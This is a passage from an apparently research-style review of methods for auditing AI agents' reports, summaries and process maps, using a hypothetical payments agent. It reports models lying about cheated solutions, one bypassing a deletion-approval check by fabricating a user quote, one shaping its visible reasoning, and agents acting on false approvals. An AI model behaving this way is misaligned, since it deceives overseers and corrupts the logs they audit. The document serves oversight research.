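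Without reasoning text, it is hard to tell whether an agent's false description of its work is a lie or a mistake. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt models to cheat. An automated grader flagged some solutions, but the model described them so convincingly that peralice at first suspected the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the code used slightly different numbers from those the model had described, which changed what the solutions did. peralice calls this lying, but describes the work as very tentative. The mismatch is good evidence that the descriptions were false, but the model may have lost track of its numbers.

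One case in Anthropic's September system card is harder to explain as carelessness. A safety check required the user's explicit approval before the model could delete something, and the model passed it by quoting words the user had never written. The user later sent an approval message, but it did not contain those words. Anthropic found this general kind of behaviour, working around restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no independent goal. Its monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. A false quotation is still a serious problem for an audit, because it puts invented evidence of approval into the log, which is otherwise the best check on a self-report.

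Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data cannot establish concealment because most of the sessions contain no reasoning text, and they say their results do not show intent. Better access to reasoning may not fully solve the problem. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and it treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

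An auditor can often act without knowing whether the agent meant to deceive. If the payments agent reports that it verified the supplier in run 412 and the log shows that it didn't, the company has to check the payment whatever the reason for the false claim. Intent matters more when the company decides what to do with the agent's other reports. If the error came from lost context, the company might change how the software compacts long sessions. Evidence of concealment would be a reason to stop relying on any self-report that nobody had compared with the log.

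## Testing with questions and planted changes

Checking a summary's claims against the trace can expose false statements, but it doesn't show how much a reader can learn from the summary. To measure that, a tester can ask the reader questions whose answers are in the trace and count how many they get right. A tester can also alter the trace and see whether the summary changes with it.

### How a question test works

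Xu and colleagues built CTXGAP, a question test for coding agents. The agents worked on real problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from open-source Python projects. Hidden tests show whether a fix works. Each agent received four instructions in turn: investigate without changing the code, implement a fix, run the tests and report, and assess the remaining risk. After each step, the researchers saved the full record and all the reports so far.

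A language model then split the record into single facts, such as a failed attempt, a decision or a remaining risk, and rated the importance of each from 1 to 3. The researchers set aside the trivial facts, rated 1, and the model wrote questions and reference answers for a sample of the rest. A reader, also a language model, answered each question three times from the reports alone and three times from the full record. A judge gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong answer or "unknown".

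The sample covered some categories of fact more thickly than others, so each question counts in proportion to the facts it represents. If a category contained $N_i$ eligible facts at that point in the run and the sample included $n_i$ of them, the score for version $v$ of the record is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(v)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_i(v)}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{N_i}{n_i}$$

where $s_i(v)$ is the average mark for question $i$. The result of the test is the gap between the score with the full record and the score with the reports. Giving the same reader both versions matters because a question that the reader fails even with the full record is no evidence against the report.

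For run 873 of the payments agent, one question might be which account the agent verified and which one it paid. A reader could answer it from the full trace but not from the line lookup → verify → lookup → pay.

### What the reports conveyed

Xu and colleagues put 4,799 questions about 37 tasks to readers with different amounts of material:

| What the reader had | Average length in characters | Score |
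|---|---|---|
| Latest report only | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Full terminal display | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full record without the model's reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| Full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The gap between the reports and the full record is 40.7 points (95% interval 37.3 to 43.8). Reading everything the terminal displayed closes about half of that gap, but it means reading four times as much text. The model's reasoning adds less than four points, which is encouraging for auditors, who often can't get it. When the researchers copied a session and questioned the agent, it answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, so it could have supplied most of the missing facts if a supervisor had known what to ask.

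The problem persisted even when the agent succeeded. In 30 of the tasks, hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the bug by the end. On questions about the final stage of those tasks, readers scored 57.1% from the reports and 91.9% from the full record. The agent had just been explicitly asked to assess the remaining risk, so it had a clear opportunity to mention problems.

Some of the missing facts would matter only to certain readers. In a task on the testing tool pytest, an agent backed up its changes and reverted the files to test the original version. A shell error then stopped the command before any test ran. The agent restored its changes from the backup and tried again, successfully. Its reports gave the test results but left out the failed attempt. A manager waiting for the fix doesn't need to know about that attempt, but an auditor checking how the agent treats users' files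 would probably want to.

To check whether the gap was mostly trivia, Xu and colleagues had two models label 200 questions by whether the fact would help a supervisor. The gap was 35.3 points for facts that one model labeled relevant, 36.4 for facts that the other did, and 36.1 for those they agreed on. So the missing information was not all trivial, but the standard was not very strict, because the models labeled roughly three quarters of the facts relevant.

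### Mentioned without enough detail

Two people examined 195 facts that readers had failed to recover from the reports. They estimated that 55.4% and 59.2% of the lost score, respectively, came from facts that the reports mentioned in too little detail to answer the question. They attributed another 42.1% and 33.7% to facts that the reports never mentioned. Insufficient detail was therefore the largest source of lost score, but it may not account for more than half, because the intervals for both estimates include 50%.

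A measure that counts mentions, like the omission score Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, would count many of these facts as covered. In the payments example, "checked the supplier's details and paid" mentions a verification in run 873 but not which details the agent checked.

Xu and colleagues then tried to repair the reports. For 99 facts in the larger category, they added another related mention, and the score did not detectably change (a difference of −0.2 points). Adding evidence from the record instead produced a score 18.9 points higher than adding the mention. That gain is somewhat overstated, because the procedure that chose the evidence had access to the reference answer. In 11 cases the added text closely resembled the answer, and excluding them reduced the gain to 13.8 points.

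The reports already mentioned all 99 facts, so it isn't surprising that a second mention had no effect. The experiment does not cover facts that a report leaves out. Even a bare mention of such a fact might help a person who can ask a follow-up question, which the reader in this test could not do.

### Can a better report close the gap?

Longer reports usually answer more questions, so a fair comparison has to hold length constant. Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the reports at 129 points in the runs, using the full record but keeping the total length about the same. The score rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. A second set of rewrites focused on the kinds of information that reports had tended to lose, and scored 75.7%. The 0.2-point difference had an interval from −1.5 to 1.8, so this focus had no detectable benefit.

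An eight-point improvement at no extra length is worthwhile, but it shows what a writer who can see the whole record could achieve, not what an agent would do if told to report better. The starting score was also higher than the main study's 52.0%, so the eight points can't simply be subtracted from the 40.7.

The wording of a developer's request matters more when the report can get longer. In a separate experiment on 30 tasks, 14 of them from the main study, the researchers kept the original reports and appended a summary. They measured the score on facts that were missing from the original reports and that a reader could not infer. A general request to summarise progress raised this score from 1.7% to 3.1%, and a fixed template raised it to 28.1%. A summary targeted at commonly lost information raised it to 60.2%, but was more than three times as long as the general summary. Under the same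 length limit as the general summary, the targeted one reached 11.0%. An agent asked only for "a summary" therefore seems to repeat mostly what it has already said.

The researchers also tested whether a missing fact would change what a supervisor does next. A language model played the supervisor and wrote the next instruction from the reports alone, from the reports plus a fact they had not conveyed, and from the reports plus a fact they had already conveyed. The instruction differed from the reports-only version in 71.8% of cases when the added fact was new and 52.5% when it was already known. With results paired by task, the difference was 18.9 points (10.2 to 28.0).

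The new facts made a difference, but the instruction is not a stable measure, because it also changed half the time after a redundant reminder. The model wrote only one instruction per condition, so some of the changes may have been chance. The researchers checked seven of the instructions written with a new fact, and only one explicitly addressed that fact. The experiment supports the idea that missing facts can affect supervision, but it doesn't show that supplying them leads to better decisions.

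### How far to trust the 40-point gap

Xu and colleagues chose the 37 tasks from a collection of 76 according to which batches were ready for analysis, rather than at random. The hardest tasks made up 10.8% of the sample but 25.0% of the collection. The gap across all 76 tasks was 43.8 points, so the selection probably did not exaggerate it.

A more serious concern is that one model, HY4-preview, extracted the facts, wrote the questions and reference answers, answered the questions and did much of the grading. This setup might favour exact file names and commands, which a good report can reasonably omit. The gap was still 36.9 points on 74 questions that two models classified as not depending on exact strings. The grading was also much more reliable than the lenient judge of claims in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study. When two people graded answers to 360 of the questions without knowing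 what the reader had seen, the gap was 40.5 points, compared with 41.0 using the model's grades.

The researchers also filtered the questions after seeing the answers. They removed 54 that the reader could never answer from the full record and two that it could always answer from the task description alone. This favours the full record by design, but it changed the gap by only about half a point.

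The strongest evidence against these concerns comes from a second pipeline, in which another model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, read the same runs, extracted its own facts, and wrote, answered and graded its own questions. The gap was 39.8 points (34.8 to 45.6), so its size doesn't depend on one model's biases, although the two models might share some of them.

Neither pipeline can show how large the gap should be. The facts came from the full record, so a reader who has that record is bound to do better than one who has only a report 4% as long. The test is most useful for comparing summaries of equal length, or for asking about facts that someone decided beforehand every summary must include.

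### Keeping the questions hidden

A program that knows the questions when it writes a summary can keep the answers and discard everything else. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, measured this effect on short reading-comprehension passages by having a model select the quarter of each passage most relevant to a known question. Readers scored 11.4 points higher on that question with the selected quarter than with a randomly chosen one. They scored 0.4 points lower on other questions about the same passage, which is indistinguishable from no difference.

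The pattern did not hold on recorded customer-service runs from tau-bench, where selecting text for the current question also helped with identifiers that later tool calls needed. But a high score on questions the summariser has seen is poor evidence of a high score on others, and auditors often think of their questions long after the summary is written.

Several benchmarks for agents' memories separate the two. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), each system processes an agent's whole trajectory once before it receives any questions. The part based on real tasks has 2,496 questions. *MMPact* (2026) includes a test with 298 multiple-choice questions, 130 of which concern a follow-up task that the summariser isn't told about.

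The summary can also bias the person who writes the questions. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) avoids this by having annotators first read the complete history and list what an agent would need to continue. They see the condensed version only after finishing the list, which they then use to look for errors. An auditor could likewise decide which facts about a payment matter before opening any summary.

### Planting a change in the trace

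A question test can only check facts that someone thought to ask about. In a planted-change test, the tester chooses the fact by inserting, deleting or altering one decision in a real trace, then has the same program summarise both versions. The score is the detection rate, the share of planted changes that the new summaries convey. No published study appears to have tested summaries of agent traces this way.

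The tester can turn an ordinary payment into a copy of run 412 by deleting the *verify* call and the second lookup, along with any later text that refers to them. To make a copy of run 873, the tester inserts *change details*, then puts the new account number into the result of the second lookup and into the payment. Without these edits to the account number, the trace contradicts itself, and the summariser may react to the contradiction instead of the decision.

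A summary of an altered run should count as a detection only if a reader can tell from it what went wrong in the run. Suppose the summary of the altered run 873 reads "updated and verified the supplier, then paid". The word "updated" is new, but the order is wrong, so a reader would conclude that the agent had verified the new account. This summary should not count, even though it differs from the original, because a reader can't tell from it that the agent paid an account it had not verified.

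For a summary that covers many runs, the tester instead replaces one ordinary run in an archive of 1,000 with an altered one and summarises the whole archive again. The one-line summary stays the same in both cases, so its detection rate is zero. The state model of Cho and colleagues would do little better, because merging hides the missing verification in run 412 and the frequency filter removes the arrow that shows when the agent changed the bank details in run 873.

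Each test needs a fresh copy of the archive with a single altered run. If a tester planted fifty altered runs together to save time, the decision would become common enough to pass the filter, and the tester would learn little about rare decisions.

The tester also has to summarise unaltered traces, because a program that warned of an unverified payment in every summary would have a perfect detection rate. Even if the summaries convey all 60 of 60 planted changes and raise no false alarms, the true miss rate could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence.

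### What similar tests have found

The closest completed test used computer programs instead of traces. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) had a model explain a program in plain English, made one change to the program and had the model explain it again. A person compared the two explanations to see whether they revealed the change. Across 150 changes to 50 short programs, GPT-4's explanations revealed 49.3% of the changes and the newer GPT-5.2's revealed 85.3%.

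On a second set of programs, GPT-4's rate fell with complexity, from 76.5% for single functions to 17.3% for programs that run several threads at once. Khatib and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 on this set. Most agent traces are far longer than these programs, so 85.3% may be too high an estimate for them, although current models may do better.

GPT-5.2 also missed more of the changes that removed, repeated or reordered statements (12 of 50) than of those that altered a value (4 of 50). A skipped verification, as in run 412, belongs to the group that GPT-5.2 missed more often.

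Some explanations failed because they were too general to cover the changed line, and others because the model described what such a program normally does. After the researchers deleted a line that advances a counter in a standard sorting program, GPT-4 still wrote that the program advanced the counter. A summariser could make the same mistake with run 412 if the agent's instructions say to verify every supplier. The test conditions were also favourable, because the judge saw both explanations side by side, whereas an auditor has only one summary.

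Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, reverse the procedure. They change a fact in the source, keep the summary as it is, and calculate how much less probable a language model finds the summary:

$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in summary $S$, given the original source $X$ or the altered source $X'$. Altering the fact in the source should make the summary less probable if the summary states that fact, and should have little effect if the summary omits it. This avoids generating a new summary, which might differ by chance.

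They tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary contained a given fact and the other omitted it. Given a random summary of each kind, the method gave the higher omission score to the one missing the fact 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. Deleting an unrelated passage brought the result down to about chance, as it should. But when the researchers subtracted the effect of rewording the fact, the figure fell to between 59% and 62%, so much of the signal came from wording rather than meaning. A planted-change test on traces should include both controls.

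Planting a fault while the agent is still working tests the agent more than the summariser. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, made tools return errors or incomplete data to four agents. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of these runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported their sum, 32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually 48,750. A summary of that run could repeat the wrong total and still be faithful to the trace.

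In 118 of the study's 2,100 runs, the planted fault never took effect because the agent did not make the call that the researchers had targeted, so testers should check that each change is present. Two model judges agreed on 94% of runs when they compared the answer with a known correct one, but on only 67% when they classified the agent's behaviour. A planted change gives judges a known answer to compare against.

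### Judging a summary by the decision it leads to

A reader may need only a few of the facts in a record to make the right decision. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, therefore skip the questions and compare decisions. They took sections of 300 quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of calls with investors, all from large US companies, and had a language model condense each to about 4% or 5% of its length. Two other models read the original and the summary and decided whether the outlook for the company's shares was negative, neutral or positive. The score is the share of documents for which the decision changed:

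$$\text{share changed} = \frac{\left|\{\, i : d(\text{summary}_i) \neq d(\text{source}_i) \,\}\right|}{N}$$

where $d$ is the decision that a text leads to and $N$ is the number of documents.

Reading the summary instead of the original changed the models' decision for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls. Some of these changes were noise, because rereading the original also changed the decision for 7.0% of filings and 5.7% of calls. The remaining effect is still large, and most of it need not involve false statements. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context back to summaries that had changed the decision, the original decision returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of other facts.

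This resembles the facts that coding agents mention without enough detail. "Verified the supplier's bank details" is true of run 873, but it misleads a reader who doesn't know that the agent then changed them. The remedy may be similar too. When Lee and colleagues told the model to keep the context needed to interpret each point, the share of changed decisions fell to 21.2% for filings, with the same length limit. For calls, whose summaries had already kept more of the context, it fell only to 22.1%.

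The financial test has limits that would also apply to an audit. Models rather than analysts made the decisions, and the decision based on the original document, which serves as the reference, may itself be wrong. An average over all documents can also hide the cases that matter. Suppose an auditor must either accept or investigate each of the 1,000 payment runs. An auditor who reads the full traces investigates runs 412 and 873, but one who reads only the one-line summary accepts every run. The decision changes in only 0.2% of runs, but those are the two that deserved an investigation. The auditor should calculate the rate of changed decisions separately for runs that deserve an investigation, and planted changes can supply enough of them.

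When an agent continues from a summary of its own work, a test of the summary should look at the agent's next action. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that restored the simulated apps in AppWorld to the same state and let the agent continue from either the raw record or the summary. Across 590 such points, the agent's first action was blocked or failed about 11 more times per 100 attempts with the summary than with the raw record. The study suggests that information can remain in a summary but become harder to act on. If so, testing the summary with questions would miss part of the damage.

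*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) traces such effects to single sentences. Chu replaced a sentence in an agent's summary with neutral filler, restored the agent to the point where it had written the summary, and reran the next stage. In one check, Chu added a false approval of a forbidden action to the summary. The agent took the action in 53 of 142 runs with the approval and in 1 of 142 without it.

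The result was different for restrictions that the agent had invented for itself. The agent asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summaries and in 119 with the false sentences neutralised. Chu had specified this test in advance, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.58). Stating the true permission stopped most of the requests, so the agent probably kept asking because it lacked a correct statement of what it was allowed to do.

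A sentence that makes no difference to the next agent can still mislead a person. An auditor who reads in the summary that publishing required approval, then finds no approval in the log, might accuse the agent of breaking a rule that never existed.

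## Testing by replay and by execution

Testers can feed the recorded traces through a workflow and count the steps it reproduces, or they can run it on new tasks and check the results. They can't do either with a prose summary. Developers often report near-perfect scores on both tests, but a workflow with such scores can still mislead an auditor.

### Four criteria for a process model

Process mining had criteria for such models before LLM agents existed. The *Process Mining Manifesto* (van der Aalst et al., 2011) lists four that compete with one another. A model with good fitness allows most of the behaviour in the log, and a precise model doesn't allow too much else. A model generalises if it also allows plausible behaviour missing from the log, which is only a sample. Simplicity means preferring the simplest model that explains the log.

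Buijs, van Dongen and van der Aalst (2013), in *Quality Dimensions in Process Discovery*, define the first two as overlaps between sets. If $L$ is the behaviour in the log and $M$ is the behaviour that the model allows, then

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{|L \cap M|}{|L|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|L \cap M|}{|M|}$$

Generalisation involves a third set, which contains everything the process could do, recorded or not. Nobody can list that set, so any score for generalisation is an estimate. Buijs and colleagues base theirs on how often replay uses each part of the model, since a part that thousands of runs have used probably holds few surprises. If the model has $n$ parts and replay uses part $i$ a total of $x_i$ times, the score is

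$$Q_g = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\sqrt{x_i}}$$

In its 1,000 runs, the payments agent made 1,999 lookups, 999 verifications, 1,000 payments and one change of bank details. A map with one box for each action scores 0.73 under the formula. Deleting the box for the change of bank details raises the score to 0.97.

The low score is a reasonable warning, because a single change of bank details is little evidence of when the agent makes such changes. But Buijs and colleagues' program searches for the model with the best weighted total on all four criteria, so the low score favors deleting the step an auditor most needs to see. Their simplicity score partly offsets this by penalizing models for missing activities.

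Generalisation matters for predicting what the agent will do next, but an auditor of past runs can mostly ignore it because the audit concerns what the log contains.

### Replaying the payments runs

Cho and colleagues define the replay fitness of one run as the share of its steps that the model can reproduce, and average this over all runs. If run $i$ has $T_i$ steps and the model can follow $k_i$ of them, the fitness for $N$ runs is

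$$\text{Fit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{k_i}{T_i}$$

On the payments map, replay of run 873 fails at the third of its five steps because the frequency filter has deleted the arrow from "verify" to "change details". The definition doesn't make clear whether replay should then skip the unmatched step or stop. If it skips the step, the map reproduces four of the five steps, but if it stops, the map reproduces only two. A tester can also count more strictly, by scoring each run as a pass or a fail, or by counting each distinct order of steps once, however many runs followed it.

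| How the tester counts | Run 412 | Run 873 | All 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, skipping the unmatched one | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9998 |
| Steps, stopping at the unmatched one | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9994 |
| Whole runs | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Distinct orders of steps | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

All four rows describe the same map and the same runs. The first three scores look excellent because 998 identical runs outweigh everything else, so a developer who reports fitness should say how they counted.

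Run 412, in which the agent paid without verifying the supplier, gets a perfect score in every row. Replay only checks whether a run's transitions are on the merged map, and both of this run's transitions are. If the agent stopped verifying suppliers altogether, its average fitness on this map would rise to 1.0.

Averages over steps can also hide common problems. Buijs and colleagues simulated a log of 100 loan applications, and one of the models they obtained from it had a fitness of 0.992. That model always included a check for existing customers, which ten of the cases had skipped. Its fitness would have been 0.90 if it had been scored by whole cases.

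Buijs and colleagues calculate fitness by finding the path through the model closest to each run, then adding a penalty for every step they have to skip or insert. A tester can set higher penalties for important activities. If the penalty for skipping any step is 1, the payments map scores about 0.9998. If the penalty for skipping a change of bank details is 100, the score drops to about 0.98, which is more likely to make someone investigate. But the tester has to know in advance which activities matter, and no penalty affects run 412, because its path is already on the map.

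### Flower models and other ways to score well

The easiest way to get perfect fitness is to use a model that allows everything, which process miners call a flower model. For the payments agent, it would have a single state from which the agent could take any of its four actions, in any order and any number of times. This model would replay all 1,000 runs, but also a run of fifty payments in a row. One of the older algorithms in Cho and colleagues' comparison produced a single-state model that accepts everything, with a fitness of 1.000.

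Standard process miners tend in the same direction on agent traces. Cho and colleagues tried three of them:

| Miner | Fitness | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive Miner | about 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Heuristic Miner | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Alpha Miner | 0.05 to 0.63 | not stated |

The paper states these averages for twelve datasets, but its detailed results cover only ten, which average 0.24 and 0.42. The Heuristic Miner had its best precision, 0.80, on a simulated telecom helpdesk, where the work followed the most constrained procedure.

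Precision scores often depend on how many of the options a model allows were never used. Buijs and colleagues count the continuations that the model allows but no run took, at each state the recorded runs reached. If the miners' precision works in roughly the same way, a score of 0.25 means that about three quarters of the options at a typical point were never used. A reader of a diagram with that score would greatly overestimate how varied the agent's behaviour was.

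The payments map has perfect precision by Buijs and colleagues' measure, because it contains only arrows that some run used. But it also allows sequences that no run followed, such as verifying the same supplier five times before paying. The measure misses these sequences because it checks each choice separately.

At the opposite extreme from a flower model is one that merely restates the log. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses such a model, with perfect fitness and perfect precision, to show that those two criteria are not enough. For the payments agent, it would look like this:

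> 998 runs: lookup → verify → lookup → pay
>
> Run 412: lookup → pay
>
> Run 873: lookup → verify → change details → lookup → pay

A process miner would call this list of variants overfitting, but an auditor should prefer it to the map because it shows both exceptions in three lines. Listing the variants works only because the payments agent has so few. A list for the coding agent SWE-agent would have 1,730 entries.

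A wrong model can even score better than the true process. When Buijs and colleagues gave fitness ten times the weight of each other criterion, their program found a model of the loan process with perfect fitness and a precision of 0.923. This model allowed the lender to approve a loan without checking the applicant's credit or calculating how much they could borrow. Both steps were compulsory in the process that generated the log, and none of the 100 cases skipped both. The true process had the same fitness as the new model and scored worse on the other three criteria.

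### What near-perfect fitness shows

Cho and colleagues built each state model from 80% of a dataset's traces and tested it on the rest. Across all twelve datasets, these small models had a fitness between 0.997 and 1.000 on the unseen traces. Most of those traces followed an overall order that had not occurred in the first 80%, but they still replayed because the model checks only which activity directly follows which, and few new pairs appeared. This is good evidence that agents in these settings keep reusing a small set of transitions.

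High fitness is weaker evidence that the models preserve what matters, because testers measure fitness after reducing each message to a short name. Traces are easier to fit when the names make fewer distinctions. When Cho and colleagues reduced SWE-agent's messages to two names, one for the user and one for the assistant, fitness rose from 0.999 to 1.000. Run 873 would also fit perfectly if every action in the payments log were called "tool call".

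To show that their models don't accept everything, Cho and colleagues tested them on fake traces. On the eight labelled datasets from real runs, the models rejected every random sequence of activities and at least 99.9% of the real sequences after shuffling. The shuffling test can separate good models from bad ones, since an older algorithm accepted 75% of the shuffled traces from the web-browsing tasks in WebArena.

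Both tests are easy for a map of this type to pass, though. SWE-agent's map has 51 transitions, while its 24 activity names could form 576 pairs, so the map allows only about one pair in eleven. A random sequence of even ten steps would almost never fit the map, and SWE-agent's runs average 87. The payments map would do just as well, because it rejects all eleven other orders of the four steps in an ordinary run. But it accepts run 412, which is the mistake that matters to an auditor.

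The test also scores fake traces more strictly than real ones. A fake trace counts as rejected if it has one disallowed step, whereas a real trace with one disallowed step loses only part of its score. The rejection rates are not comparable with the miners' precision, although Cho and colleagues set them side by side. A fair comparison would require running the same fake traces through the miners' models or calculating the same precision score for all the methods.

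A run's fitness also barely predicts whether it succeeded. When Cho and colleagues used fitness alone to separate failed runs from successful ones, they scored about 0.50, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores based on other features, such as how often the agent visited each state and how surprising its transitions were, reached up to 0.94. Failed runs consist mostly of familiar transitions, so they fit the map as well as other runs do.

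A process model's fitness doesn't show whether explanations based on it are correct, either. In *M2-PALE*, Qian, Zhao and Miller (2026) record 100 games for each side of a small version of checkers, played by a search program rather than a language model. They extract process models from the moves and have GPT-5 use them to explain why the program recommended one move and dismissed another. High fitness would show that a model can reproduce the recorded moves, but GPT-5 could still give the wrong reasons for them.

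### One map for four language models

The customer-service benchmark tau2-bench includes runs of the same tasks by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cho and colleagues built one map from all four models' runs, and it scored 1.000 for fit on each model's runs. They conclude that an agent's tools, tasks and prompts shape the structure of its behaviour more than the language model does.

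The perfect score was close to guaranteed. Merging keeps every transition that any of the four models made, so only the filter for one-off transitions, or a new pair of steps in the test runs, could lower the score. Building a map from one model's runs and testing it on the others' is more informative. Average fitness was then 0.962 for the airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom. These scores are not perfect, so each model sometimes took steps that another had not. The separate maps shared 80% to 92% of their transitions.

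Cho and colleagues' conclusion is plausible, but part of the similarity comes from the method. The boxes on the map are named after the tools, and all four models had the same tools, so their maps were bound to have nearly the same boxes. A proper test would also require changing the tools or prompts while keeping the language model the same.

This kind of summary is therefore a poor way for an auditor to tell models apart. Suppose the company replaces the model behind its payments agent, and the new model skips verification in half of its runs. The old map would still fit every run perfectly. An auditor who compared the counts would see verifications fall from 999 to about 500, but one who compared only the diagrams or the fitness scores would not notice the change.

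The models in Cho and colleagues' study differed in ways that fitness did not measure. A classifier trained on one model's runs to predict failures scored 0.877 on average for that model but 0.786 for the others. The four models may have taken mostly the same steps, but they took them with different frequencies and did not all fail in the same way.

### Running the workflow

An execution test gives the workflow a new task and checks the result, while replay starts from old traces. García-Carrasco and colleagues' AppWorld workflows for three tasks, involving artists, alarms and songs, solved all 30 new test cases, ten for each task. The agent that had produced the original traces solved 29 of them. A typical run took the workflow 0.6 seconds and the agent 46 seconds.

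Even with thirty successes out of thirty, the true success rate could still be as low as 90%, and García-Carrasco and colleagues don't claim that the workflows are better than the agent. The agent failed once, when it changed the right alarms correctly but returned a time as its answer when the task called for none. The result shows that the workflows can do the same work much faster, at least for the kinds of request in the traces.

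Execution is a demanding test in some respects, because AppWorld compares the contents of its databases with the result the task required and checks for unwanted changes elsewhere. A workflow that passed the wrong value between steps or left out a necessary action would usually fail. In an earlier compilation, a workflow made every requested change but never signaled that it had finished, so the task remained incomplete. A reader could easily miss that omission in a diagram. When executed, the workflows that the compiler had built from a single trace also failed most of their cases for two of the three tasks.

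But a test of the final result can't detect a missing step that leaves the result unchanged. Suppose a compiler reduces the payments process to lookup → pay. Whenever the bank details on record are correct, this workflow pays the right amount to the right account, so it passes a test of the final state. Checks and other read-only steps are therefore the most likely to disappear without affecting the score.

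A tester can fix this by adding cases in which the supplier's bank details are false and the correct result is no payment, so that a workflow without verification would fail. Such cases are well worth including before a workflow handles money. Passing them would show that the workflow checks accounts when it runs, but not that the agent had checked them.

For some runs, an inaccurate account even scores better on execution than a faithful one. A faithful workflow of run 412 has no verification step, so it would pay a fraudster and fail the new cases. Adding that step would make the workflow pass, but it would then misdescribe the run. A faithful account of a failed run should usually fail when executed. García-Carrasco and colleagues used only successful traces, so this conflict did not arise in their study.

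### Nine workflows from three sets of traces

García-Carrasco and colleagues recompiled the traces for each of their three tasks twice, which gave them nine workflows including the originals. Each workflow had 13 to 20 steps and solved all its test cases. The researchers point out that six recompilations can't prove that the compiler is reliable, but do show that their main result didn't depend on one lucky compilation.

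The workflows differed in length and in which decisions they left to a model. In the first version of the song workflow, ordinary code reads from the request whether to delete songs from before or after the given year. In the other two, a model decides which the user meant. An auditor checking whether a model's judgement had determined which songs to delete would get a different answer depending on the version.

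None of the three describes how the original agent worked. The agent called a language model about 13 times per run on the song task, while the first workflow never calls one. García-Carrasco and colleagues also tried a third method, putting all the traces for a task into one prompt and having a model write a single program for each new case. That method solved all 30 cases too. The agent, the workflows and the one-off programs got nearly the same results in different ways, so a correct result is very weak evidence of how the agent worked.

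A more direct way to test faithfulness would be to restore AppWorld to its state at the start of an original run, execute the workflow there and compare its calls with those in the trace. The compiler already runs its workflows against the traced cases, but it compares the changes they make to the apps. Comparing the calls would also reveal missing reads and checks. A workflow meant for reuse would lack many of the original calls, so someone would have to decide which omissions matter.

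### Checking that verification came before payment

Fitness, precision and success rates are averages, so they are poorly suited to checking a rule that should never be broken. The *Process Mining Manifesto* recommends investigating rare behaviour by conformance checking, which means comparing the log with a model to find where they disagree. The model can be a single rule that a program tests on each trace.

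The simplest version of the rule says that some verification must come before every payment. If $a_j$ is the action at step $j$ of a run, the rule is

$$a_j = \text{pay} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an } i < j \text{ with } a_i = \text{verify}$$

Run 412 breaks this rule, but run 873 satisfies it. The rule also accepts a payment that follows a failed verification. To catch both problems, the auditor can require that the verification succeeded and that the two account numbers match:

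$$a_j = \text{pay} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an } i < j \text{ with } a_i = \text{verify},\; \text{result}_i = \text{yes},\; \text{account}_i = \text{account}_j$$

Both runs break this version. Another rule could forbid the agent to change bank details between verification and payment. That rule catches run 873, but it would miss a case in which an employee edited the record at that point, so comparing the account numbers is safer. The comparison has to use the traces because the map contains no account numbers.

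The program can report a violation even when the agent did nothing wrong. If the agent had verified the same supplier an hour earlier in another run, the program would still flag the payment unless the auditor had written the rule to cover earlier runs. It would also raise a false alarm if the software had failed to record the verification. If the payment itself was missing from the log, the program would miss any violation.

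A state model can sometimes answer the question without a search through the traces. Cho and colleagues prove that merging never removes a path that some run took. So if every path to "pay" on an unfiltered map passes through "verify", no run behind that map paid without a verification. But a path that skips verification doesn't prove that a run skipped it, because merging gives the payments map such a path even if no run took it.

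The map would be much more useful if the agent normally paid straight after verifying, without a second lookup. An arrow from "lookup" to "pay" would then appear only if some run had skipped the check. But if just one run had skipped it, the frequency filter would delete that arrow, and the map would seem to prove that every payment followed a verification. A map can therefore show that something never happened only if the filter is off.

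## What reviewers catch and miss when they work from a workflow

A workflow that contains evidence of an error helps only if a reviewer notices that evidence. Few experiments have tested whether reviewers do. In the most direct one, Wu and colleagues compared reviews done with and without the graph that their program, Trace2Flow, draws of a single finished run.

### Four failed runs and twenty reviewers

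The 20 participants used AI agents at least once a week. Seven had also built or edited an automated workflow in the past month. The researchers adapted the tasks from public templates for n8n, a tool in which users build automations by connecting boxes on a screen. The tasks were to screen three CVs for a job, sort news articles, organise information about books and process customer reviews.

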